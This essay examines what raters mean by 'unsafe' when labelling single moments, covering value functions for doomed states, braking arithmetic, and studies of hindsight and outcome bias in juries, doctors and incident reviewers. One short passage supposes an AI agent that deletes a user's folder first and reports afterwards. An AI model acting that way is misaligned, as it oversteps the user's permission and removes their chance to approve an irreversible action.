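# What human raters are judging when they flag a situation as unsafe

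## What can "unsafe" mean when a rater sees only one moment?

A safety label is a person's verdict that a situation is safe or unsafe. Companies, regulators and researchers collect these labels in large numbers, often from people who see very little of what happened: one frame from a dashboard camera, a few seconds of video, an entry in a patient's chart, or a single step in the log of an AI agent (a program that carries out a task through a series of actions). A snapshot label is a safety label given to one such moment or short clip rather than to a whole history.

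Accident reviewers give labels of this kind. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucks and buses in the United States. Under its *Crash Preventability Determination Program (CPDP)* (2024), reviewers decide whether a driver could have prevented a crash. They have no personal knowledge of the crash and work from a police report, plus any photographs and videos the trucking company sends. In the protocol from *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, trained staff rate near-crashes from video and basic charts of the car's motion. Robot supervisors give a snapshot label whenever they press a stop button because of what they see. AI developers hire raters to mark a chatbot's answer, or one action in an agent's log, as harmful or acceptable.

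Two raters who disagree about a frame may agree about every distance and speed in it and differ only in what they take "unsafe" to mean. The word has at least four readings:

- Harm is happening now (present harm). The car is touching the truck, or the drug is already damaging the patient's kidneys.
- Nobody can avoid the harm any longer (unavoidable harm). The car has not yet touched the truck, but no braking or steering will keep them apart.
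- Harm is likely, given how this agent will behave (expected harm). A good enough driver could still stop, and the rater does not expect this driver to do so.
- The act broke a standard of care (breach of care). Whoever was in charge did something that a competent person would not have done, whether or not harm follows.

When a form has only one box for "unsafe", raters who read the word differently can give the same mark to very different scenes. One rater might mark a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction at three in the morning, because the driver breached a standard of care, even though nobody was hurt. Another might mark a driver whose brakes fail without warning, because a collision may be unavoidable, even though the driver did everything right.

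### Failure states and doomed states

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and other changing systems, defines present harm and unavoidable harm precisely. It describes a situation by a state, s, which lists everything that affects what happens next: where the car is, how fast it is going, and which way it points. A failure state is one in which the harm is already happening, such as a collision.

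A margin function l(s) gives every state a number, negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. Engineers typically use the distance to the nearest failure, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving that machines stay safe. A margin of 3 can then mean that the machine is three metres from the nearest failure.

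Present harm is l(s) < 0, and a rater can usually judge it from the frame alone. Engineers who train robots from camera images often collect this label. In one experiment in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car drove among obstacles, and each image was labeled −1 if the car was colliding and 1 otherwise. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also used −1 and 1 to mark visible hazards, for robot tasks that included pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. Labels like these take little effort to collect, and different raters should mostly agree on them, but a frame from a tenth of a second before the impact counts as safe.

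Unavoidable harm takes more machinery, because it concerns everything that could still happen. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. If the agent starts in state s and follows a policy π, it passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where s₀ is s itself. Each has its margin, and the smallest of them measures how close this particular future comes to disaster, or how far into it. Now let the agent choose the policy that makes this worst moment as good as possible:

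V(s) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ) ]

V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from state s onward if it follows the safest available policy. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually reaches a failure state, and s is called a doomed state. Seo and colleagues describe V as how close the robot comes to failure "despite its best efforts". V is a value function, meaning that it gives each state a number for how well things will go from there under a given policy, in this case the safest one.

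V uses the minimum margin over time, so safe driving before and after a collision can't make up for it, as it could if V averaged the margins. Every failure state is also doomed, because the minimum includes the present moment, when the margin is already negative.

One can find the doomed states by working backwards. The value function obeys the equation

V(s) = min { l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

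where a is an action and s′ is the state it leads to. In practice this means marking every failure state, then marking every state in which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeating until a pass adds nothing new. The doomed states form a border around the failures, and the border is wider where the agent has less room to act. Wang and colleagues work this out for a model car that can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each second and has to stay on a race track. The region from which the car can stay on the track forever shrinks inward from the edges as its speed rises, because a faster car needs more distance to slow down or turn away. A still photograph of the car near the edge therefore fits either label. It records where the car is and leaves out how fast it is going.

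Human raters do not solve this equation, and they seldom know its inputs, such as the grip of the road or the wear on the brakes. A rater who calls a scene hopeless is relying on a guess about the best anyone could do from there.

### The expected driver in place of the best one

Most people who call a traffic scene dangerous do not mean that a perfect driver would crash. They mean that this driver might. To express that, take the best policy out of the formula and put in a fixed one:

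V(s; π) = min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ), where the agent follows π

Wang and colleagues call this the policy-conditioned safety value. When a rater looks at a snapshot, π is the assumed policy, meaning the behaviour the rater takes for granted when imagining what happens next. It may be a guess about the person in the picture, about people in general, or about a machine the rater has watched before.

No fixed policy can beat the best one, so V(s; π) is never larger than V(s). *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function (2023)* uses this fact to train safety monitors, taking the margin that one known policy secures as a lower bound on the best policy's margin. A scene that is safe with an ordinary driver is therefore not doomed, but a scene that is unsafe with an ordinary driver may or may not be doomed.

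Whether a situation is unsafe can depend heavily on the assumed policy. For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a straight road, with a stopped truck 20 m ahead and brakes that can slow it by 7 m/s every second. This example ignores steering. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before stopping, which here is 225/14, or about 16.1 m. It also travels 15 m for every second of delay before braking starts.

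| Who is driving | Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed | Room left out of 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal driver | none | 0 m | 16.1 m | 3.9 m |
| An automated controller | 0.2 s | 3 m | 19.1 m | 0.9 m |
| A human driver | 1 s | 15 m | 31.1 m | −11.1 m |

The last column gives the value function, with the gap to the truck as the margin. A negative value is the extra distance the car would have needed to stop. V(s) is 3.9 m, so the state is not doomed. With the controller, the car stops about 0.9 m short of the truck. With the human driver, the car is 5 m from the truck when the brakes take effect, and it hits the truck at roughly 12 m/s.

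Raters shown the same frame will correctly label it safe if they picture the controller driving and unsafe if they picture the human driver. A sharper image or a more exact speed would not resolve their disagreement. At this speed, the labels differ whenever the gap is between 19.1 m and 31.1 m. The car crosses that 12 m in 0.8 s, the difference between the two delays. Below 16.1 m, even immediate braking can't prevent a collision. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it would need 22.5 m to stop, and a collision would already be unavoidable in the same frame.

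Steering into an empty lane beside the truck can sometimes prevent a crash when braking can't. A rater whose frame cuts off the next lane has to guess whether that option exists.

A rater's judgment also depends on how far ahead they look. The human driver in the example hits the truck about 1.4 s after the snapshot, so a rater who imagines only the next second finds no collision, whoever is driving. Wang and colleagues describe a version of V(s; π) with a discount rate, which sets how much weight later moments get. The value reduces to the present margin l(s) when the rate is at its maximum and covers the whole future when the rate is zero. In this sense, present harm and expected harm are two ends of one scale, and a rater may be using any point on it without realizing it.

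Raters can also disagree about what counts as "likely". The table gives each driver a single delay, but a real driver's delay varies from moment to moment, and the car stops in time only if the delay stays under about 0.26 s. For such a driver, expected harm is the probability that the delay is longer than that, and the rater still has to decide how high that probability must be to call the situation unsafe. Two raters who assume the same policy and agree that the chance of a crash is one in twenty can still give different labels.

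This applies to more than cars. Suppose a log ends just as an AI agent is about to clear out a folder. The files are probably safe if the agent asks its user before deleting anything, but they may be gone if it deletes first and reports afterwards. The log up to that point is the same in both cases.

### Judging the act against a standard of care

A rater who uses "unsafe" to mean a breach of care is judging whether someone behaved as they should have, rather than predicting what will happen. FMCSA applies a detailed version of this standard to truck crashes. It counts a crash as preventable if a driver with "normal judgment and foresight" would have seen that such an accident might happen and could have avoided it without risking a different mishap. The reviewer therefore starts from an actual crash and imagines what a normal driver could have done differently.

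FMCSA also counts a crash as preventable, however the driver braked, if the driver or truck was legally barred from the road at the time, for instance because a post-crash inspection found an out-of-service violation. A model that treated such labels as facts about distances and speeds would learn something partly false. FMCSA allows a third answer, "undecided", when the documents do not support a conclusion, but a rater with only two options has to assign uncertain cases to one of them.

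Regulators hold automated cars to a similar standard. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver that an older UN rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, Regulation 157, provides as guidance on which crashes are preventable. In one model, when another car cuts in ahead, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then takes 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

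The regulation applies that model's figures to cut-ins, but they can also illustrate the case of the car behind the stopped truck. The model would need about 36 m to stop, so by its standard no competent driver could have prevented a crash from 20 m away. The human driver, with a one-second delay, reacted slightly faster than the benchmark, so the reaction shows no breach even though the frame shows expected harm. But a careful driver is unlikely to have been doing 54 km/h so close to a truck standing in plain view, so any breach probably came several seconds earlier, outside the frame. There may have been no breach if the truck had just swerved in from a side road and stopped.

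Two official models of a competent driver disagree with each other and with actual drivers about when to brake. Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, removed the real driver's evasive action from each, and let the two models respond in simulation. The model described above tended to brake later than the real drivers had, and crashed in three events where they had avoided a crash. The other model generally braked much earlier than the drivers had, and may be too sensitive to sideways movements of the other car. The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because human drivers avoided a crash in nearly every such event in the source data and in all 38 of those tested. Even so, raters who each rely on their own unwritten idea of a competent driver are unlikely to agree more closely than the models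 do.

### What the frame leaves out

Three things a single frame doesn't show can determine how a rater labels it: the policy the rater assumes, the counterfactual and the outcome. In the braking scene, different assumptions about the policy were enough on their own to make raters disagree.

Some labels depend on a counterfactual, something that could have happened but didn't, which a person uses as a comparison. The US road-safety agency NHTSA defines a crash as any contact with an object that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, which is the plainest form of present harm. A near-crash is a circumstance that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre. Calling the manoeuvre required means comparing the drive with one in which the driver did nothing and presumably hit something. NHTSA puts near-crashes at roughly 10 to 15 times the number of crashes, so most of the dangerous events in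 a data set of this kind are collisions that were avoided.

Raters can also call the same event "unsafe" after comparing it with different imagined versions of it. One rater might imagine the driver reacting half a second later and conclude that the driver escaped only narrowly, by luck. Another might imagine the driver keeping a longer distance from the start and criticize the driver for letting an avoidable situation develop.

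When a rater knows how a situation ended, the outcome can influence the label. Suppose a reviewer labels a frame safe after watching the controller stop short of the truck, then labels the same frame unsafe after watching the human driver crash. These labels could come from careful thought about reaction times or from simply judging the frame by each outcome.

Psychologists distinguish two ways that knowing an outcome can distort a judgement. Hindsight bias distorts estimates of probability, because people who know that an event happened judge it to have been more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by its result, even though the rater has all the information the decider had. It can occur even when nobody disputes how probable the result was.

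A medical case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. If the man dies, a reviewer who hasn't seen the 8% figure might show hindsight bias by declaring that anyone could have seen a one-in-four risk. A reviewer who accepts the 8% figure but still thinks worse of the physician's decision because the man died shows outcome bias.

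Baron and Hershey's raters, 20 undergraduates, knew the 8% figure. They scored the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and each of them judged both endings, at separate points in a list of 15 cases. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The rating of the physician's choice thus fell from roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to a toss-up, although the patient and the odds were the same. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer rarely has an agreed probability to work from, and, as Baron and Hershey point out, the two biases can then push the verdict in the same direction.

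## How much does knowing the outcome change the judgement?

Researchers measure the effect of knowing the outcome by giving several groups of people the same account of an event and changing only the ending. One group, the foresight condition, may read no ending. If people are assigned to groups at random, a consistent gap between the groups' answers comes from the ending. In most of these experiments the ending affected raters' judgements, but how much depended heavily on what they were judging.

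### Estimates of how likely the event was

In experiments from 1975, which a medical journal republished as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a campaign that British forces in India began in 1814 against Gurkhas raiding from Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read no ending. The other four groups each read a different ending, presented as true, so three of them read something false.

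Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, which also included a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The estimate for the reported ending was higher in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

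The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on a seven-point scale if they read no ending, 5.78 if they read that the British won, and 4.11 if they read that the Gurkhas won. A reviewer who knows that a drive ended in a crash may likewise give extra weight to details in the frame that fit a crash.

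Asking students to ignore the outcome did not significantly reduce its effect. Fischhoff asked a new class of 80 to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told an ending, compared with 10.8 points in the original experiment. Another 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

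Memory is also a poor guide to what people thought beforehand. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. A rater who claims to have thought a situation unsafe before learning the outcome may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

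Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran the experiment in which people are asked to ignore the ending. They tested 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, publicly registered their plan, reran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures, but the two failures report their main result in almost the same words and may rest on the same data. For short, emotionally neutral stories about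 strangers, hindsight bias is therefore less well established than its fame suggests. The experiments on accidents and medical harm use different material.

### Ratings of how good the decision was

The bypass case was one of seven matched pairs in Baron and Hershey's experiment. Across all seven, raters scored a decision an average of 0.70 points higher on the seven-point scale when it turned out well. But they gave both versions the same score in 46% of the comparisons, favoured the success in 44% and the failure in 9%. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

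One pair of cases showed no effect. A physician ordered a test so inaccurate that its result should not have changed the treatment, then treated the patient anyway. Raters scored the decision to order the test at 1.15 when the treatment worked and 1.20 when it did not.

Baron and Hershey asked their last eight participants whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven rated successes higher. Four of the eight also said they had not let the outcome count, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

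*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, as most reviewers do, and so had no earlier answer to repeat. The physician's decision scored 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the choice, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Both gaps were larger than in the original experiment, but the sizes are hard to compare because the design changed.

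The online participants also disagreed with the original ones about whether the outcome should count. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Most of these raters therefore considered a bad result a reason to mark the decision down, so the effect may not be an error. Only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96).

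Neither version of the experiment included people who saw no ending, so the gap could come from extra credit after a success, extra blame after a failure, or both.

A rater might also suspect that a physician whose patient dies had missed something the written case leaves out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters scored his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They scored his decision to take the sure money at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so their ratings also varied with the result of the option he turned down.

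Outcomes can also affect how people expect somebody to behave next. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would draw cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck whose mix of colours nobody knew, then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The losing classmate had made the better choice, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch, while a red card is a reason to stay. In the terms used for snapshot labels, luck had changed the students' assumed policy for the classmate.

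The effect was much weaker when 25 raters predicted physicians' future competence on a scale where 50 meant the middle of the American profession and 100 meant the top. They rated physicians only 3.4 points higher after good outcomes than after bad ones, and gave the same rating in 62% of the comparisons. Baron and Hershey had told the raters that the physician did not perform the procedure and had no information the raters lacked. They had also excluded anyone who thought outcomes should affect the competence rating.

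### A flood, a drawbridge and a yes-or-no verdict

A rater who has to tick "safe" or "unsafe" must turn a sense of risk into a verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a legal version of this task. American negligence law asks whether someone took reasonable care given what they knew before the accident. A common test, the Hand formula, counts a person as careless if they left out a precaution for which

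B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause.

The participants, 76 Stanford undergraduates, each listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge that the city of Duluth had built over a river. The river usually froze in winter, and ice, debris or a loose boat could jam under the bridge and flood the land upstream. An operator on duty could raise the bridge in time, but would cost $100,000 for the winter. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so under the formula the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

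Actors playing witnesses gave every group practically the same evidence about that chance. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector with ten years on the job had never seen a boat break loose in winter. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in his 40 years, but he could not recall the particular occasions.

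In the foresight condition, 25 students heard this evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. Another 26 heard it at a trial. The city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. The judge told these students to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision. The last 25 heard the same trial with added warnings about hindsight.

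Only 6 of the 25 planners (24%) wanted the operator. At the trial without warnings, 15 of the 26 students acting as jurors (57.7%) found the city negligent for not having one. Most jurors therefore faulted the city for a choice that about three-quarters of the planners would have made.

The probability estimates changed far less than the verdicts. Among students who wanted the operator or blamed the city, the average estimate was 15.9% at the planning meeting and 17.8% across the two trials. Among students who took the other side, the averages were 7.0% and 6.5%. Weighting these averages by the number of students on each side gives an overall estimate of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. The 10% threshold lies between the two, so a rise of about four points accompanied more than a doubling in the rate of adverse verdicts. A form that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" can also magnify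 a small change in perceived risk if many of its cases lie close to the rater's threshold.

That reading holds only if the students estimated the risk first and then applied the rule. The data fit either order, and as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, some students may have decided whom to blame first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match.

The warnings made almost no difference. The judge in that version reminded jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter, watching for a flood that never came. Even so, 14 of 25 (56.0%) held the city responsible. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since the margin of error on the difference is roughly 27 percentage points either way. But Fischhoff's students, who also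 tried to set the ending aside, did little better. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the jurors only had to think about other endings, whereas participants in more successful experiments had to state reasons for them or list supporting facts.

The trial differed from the planning meeting in other ways besides the flood. A trial encourages people to look for someone to blame, and the jurors heard nothing about the plaintiff's burden of proof, which may have made them more willing to find against the city. They also decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have. However, the jurors showed no general hostility to the city's side. Those who heard the trial without warnings rated the city's lawyer more highly than the planners rated his counterpart at the meeting.

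Potential jurors, as well as students, respond this way in legal cases. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults called for jury service considered a claim that police had carried out illegal searches. Both groups sympathized more with the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence, even though the legality of a search does not depend on what it finds.

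### Professionals reviewing their own field

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) found that a panel of experienced anaesthesiologists was about 30% more likely to judge care substandard when the patient's injury was severe. They took 21 summaries of cases in which an anaesthetic had led to a complication and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury. Mild, temporary injuries became severe and permanent, and vice versa. Since the patient was harmed in every version, the effect comes from the severity of the harm rather than from learning that something had gone wrong.

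*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reaction among supervisors of trainee doctors. The 62 supervisors, nearly all general practitioners, had practised for an average of 19.5 years. Each reviewed six written cases in which a trainee settled on one plausible diagnosis without considering or testing for another. In one case, a trainee assumed that a patient who was short of breath had pneumonia and gave antibiotics without checking for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The patient recovered in one version and deteriorated because of a clot in the other. Each supervisor read three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones, and never saw both versions of the same case.

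Supervisors gave the trainees' identical reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome determined whether the average score was a pass. Supervisors also wrote 31% more points of criticism after a bad outcome, but the same amount of praise. When they scored the trainees again after writing this feedback, the gap was unchanged.

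About 97% of the points in the feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning, and the share was slightly higher after bad endings than after good ones. Raters made specific criticisms of the diagnostic work and rarely mentioned how the patient fared. Asking raters to justify a label may therefore not reveal that the outcome influenced it. Van Sassen and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment by Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in a diagnostic process when it led to a wrong diagnosis as when the same process led to the right one.

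The trainee failed to consider a dangerous alternative in both versions, so supervisors who saw the patient recover may have been too lenient, rather than the others too harsh. As in the bypass experiments, nobody rated the cases without an ending, so the scores can't show which group's ratings were further from those they would have given without knowing the outcome.

### Questions that respond to severity and one that did not

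Hospitals usually investigate an incident after learning how badly it hurt the patient. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three fictional hospital incidents: a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each incident came with investigation findings that stayed the same however badly the patient was harmed. Every participant read about one incident with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one that ended in death. They answered several questions and chose up to five recommendations from a list of eight that included two punitive ones.

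| Rating or choice | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible staff were for causing the incident (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| How important it was to investigate (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Members of the public who chose a punitive recommendation | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff who chose one | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
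| Patient-safety experts who chose one | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

Lea and colleagues predicted that ratings of both responsibility and avoidability would rise with the severity of the harm. Responsibility rose by about a quarter of a point between the mildest and the worst outcome, but avoidability stayed flat. Avoidability ratings had room to rise, since ratings of the importance of investigating started at almost the same level and climbed to 4.73 on the same scale. Participants apparently thought that staff could have avoided a fatal fall about as easily as a harmless one, but still held them more responsible for the fatal one.

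The wording of the two questions may explain why. Whether an incident was avoidable depends largely on its causes, which the investigation's findings describe the same way each time. To say how responsible someone was, a rater also has to decide how much a lapse matters, and the harm can influence that decision. In the drawbridge case, everyone accepted that an operator could have prevented the flood. The jurors had the harder question of whether the risk had justified the cost of an operator, and no witness could give them the probability of a flood.

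Hindsight could still have affected the avoidability ratings, even though they were flat. Every version described an incident that had already happened, and only its severity varied, so knowing that someone fell may have raised the ratings to about 4 in all three conditions. To test this, researchers would have to show some participants the same ward before any fall and ask whether staff should be doing something differently, as Kamin and Rachlinski did with the bridge.

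"Responsible" can also mean more than one thing. Aiyer and colleagues asked how responsible the physician or patient was for the decision to operate. Ratings averaged 6.01 out of 7 after successes and 5.51 after failures, the opposite of what they had expected. People may have read the question as asking who deserved credit for a good choice, whereas Lea and colleagues asked who had caused an incident. Two forms that both ask about responsibility could therefore produce labels that shift in opposite directions when the outcome changes.

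A higher estimate of the risk does not fully explain the added blame, either. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. When a patient was harmed, the nurses judged the harm to have been more probable and the colleague more responsible. But among nurses who read about the same outcome, those who gave higher probabilities did not reliably assign more responsibility. So even if raters agreed on the danger, much of the outcome's effect on blame might remain, as it did in the bypass case when the risk was known to be 8%.

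The experiments suggest that knowing the outcome can change probability estimates, ratings of a decision and verdicts on whether care was acceptable, with the largest changes in judgements of whether someone did well or badly. Judgements of whether a particular step could have prevented the event seem less affected, but the evidence for that is mainly one result that showed no difference.

### Whether expertise protects

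Senior doctors seem to be less affected than students. In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) surveyed 181 doctors and medical students in the United States. Participants judged a friend's bets on a coin toss, which had good, even or poor odds and which the friend either won or lost. For each participant, they added up how much better the winning bets were rated, on a scale from −12 to 12, with zero meaning the result made no difference. Students averaged 1.8 and attending physicians, who are fully qualified, averaged 0.6. About half of the whole sample scored above zero and nearly all the rest scored exactly zero, so here too the average combines people who favoured the winning bets with people whose ratings were unaffected by the result.

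The gap between students and attending physicians was similar for medical decisions, at 1.2 against 0.3, but the differences between levels of seniority just missed statistical significance. That part of the survey is also harder to interpret because it compared a pacemaker operation, a hip replacement and the removal of excess abdominal skin in three different patients, and a doctor could rate those decisions differently for sound medical reasons.

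Seniority involves more than experience, since older participants showed more outcome bias once Liaw and colleagues took professional level into account. They suggest that senior doctors may have learned over their careers to separate luck from judgement, or may be more confident and so less willing to revise a first opinion. If confidence is the reason, a senior reviewer's labels would be consistent but not necessarily better.

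In the hospital incidents, Lea and colleagues found weaker effects of severity among 41 people with expertise in patient safety than among other participants. The experts were also less inclined to hold staff responsible in the first place. But their use of punitive recommendations rose with severity about as much as other participants' did. Six of the 41 chose at least one when the patient came to little or no harm, and 10 did when the patient died, a rise of about 10 percentage points. The rise was 9 points for the public and 13 for healthcare staff. There were too few experts to say much about the differences between these rises.

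Expertise thus appears to reduce the influence of outcomes on some judgements without removing it. The anaesthesiologists and supervisors were reviewing the kind of work they did every day, and their verdicts still changed when the outcome did.

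## Is it always a mistake to let the outcome count?

An outcome is sometimes good evidence, because a rater can learn from it about a risk that nobody could see at the time. Researchers usually call it a bias when the outcome changes a rater's judgement, but whether the rater is right to use the outcome depends on the question on the form and on what the decision-maker knew that the rater does not.

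### What a crash reveals about a hidden risk

Take a thousand dashboard frames that look identical, each showing a car entering a bend at the same speed on a cold morning. In 100 of them there is ice on the road that neither the camera nor the driver can see, and the car has a 0.5 chance of crashing. In the other 900 there is no ice and the chance is 0.01. On average, 50 of the cars on ice crash and 9 of the others do. Before anyone knows the ending, the risk in any one frame is therefore

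0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

Now a rater learns that one particular car crashed. Of the 59 crashes, 50 happened on ice, so the probability that this bend was icy rises from 10% to about 85%. The rater's estimate of the risk this car was running, meaning the chance of a crash if it took the same bend again in the same conditions, becomes

50/59 × 0.5 + 9/59 × 0.01 ≈ 0.43

This applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. A safe passage is also evidence, but much weaker, and lowers the estimate from 0.059 to about 0.036.

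The crash does not change what the driver should have known. The driver could see only what the frame shows, and for a frame like this the right estimate of the risk was 0.059. Suppose a careful driver slows down only when the risk is above 10%, the threshold in the drawbridge experiment. Then the bend was probably very dangerous, but keeping the same speed was a reasonable decision. A rater who has one box for both "was it dangerous?" and "was it a bad decision?" will get one of them wrong.

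The estimate rises only because the frames differ in a way that nobody can see. If all thousand bends carried a risk of exactly 0.059, a crash would be bad luck and the estimate would not change. The bypass operation, with its known 8% death rate, was such a case.

### When the outcome is evidence about the decider

A crash can also be evidence about the driver, if the driver knew things that the rater does not. Suppose that half of the drivers on icy bends had felt their wheels slip a minute earlier and kept their speed, and that no driver on the other bends had felt anything. Before the outcome is known, the chance that a given driver ignored such a warning is 5%. Among the 59 crashes, about 25 (42%) involve a driver who did. A reviewer who learns of a crash therefore has good reason to ask whether the driver felt the wheels slip, although the driver more likely than not had no warning.

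Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, gives two conditions under which it is rational to infer from a bad outcome that a decision was bad. The people under review may have been able to know about the risk, and they may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. Both conditions often hold in court. They hold less often for an AI agent if its log records everything it read, because the rater then has the same information as the agent. Baron and Hershey also accept the inference, so they gave their raters the odds.

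The philosopher Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defends hindsight on the grounds that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. Learning that a train derailed therefore makes it more likely that the railway had evidence of the danger, including observations by long-serving staff that no briefing paper can convey. Hedden adds that even a rater who has all the railway's evidence may be unsure how to interpret it, and that the outcome can help with this too. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person turns out to have the cancer, the version that gives 0.999 is much more likely to be right.

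Raters of real scenes often aren't given a figure such as one icy bend in ten, so a crash is some evidence that ice is more common than they had assumed. If an experienced driver would have known how common it is, raters may also be right to raise their estimate of what the driver should have expected above 0.059.

Hedden concedes that people can shift their estimates too far, or shift them for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a wish for closure. The argument shows that some shift can be rational, but not how large it should be. Sanchirico argues that it is still irrational to use the ending when estimating what you would have thought without it, which is what Fischhoff's students did.

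### The argument in court

American judges have disagreed about whether juries should use outcomes. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 federal appeals case, a police officer approached a car with a robbery suspect in the passenger seat. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The driver was unarmed. When the driver's family sued, a majority of the judges held that this fact was irrelevant to whether the officer had acted reasonably, because the jury must not have more information than the officer had when he fired.

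Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts should consider outcomes more often than they do. In the *Sherrod* case, the officer who shot a driver said the driver had moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, and other witnesses disputed this. The dissenting judges thought that the absence of a weapon could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. On this view, the jury can use the outcome to decide what the officer saw, but not whether shooting was a reasonable response to it.

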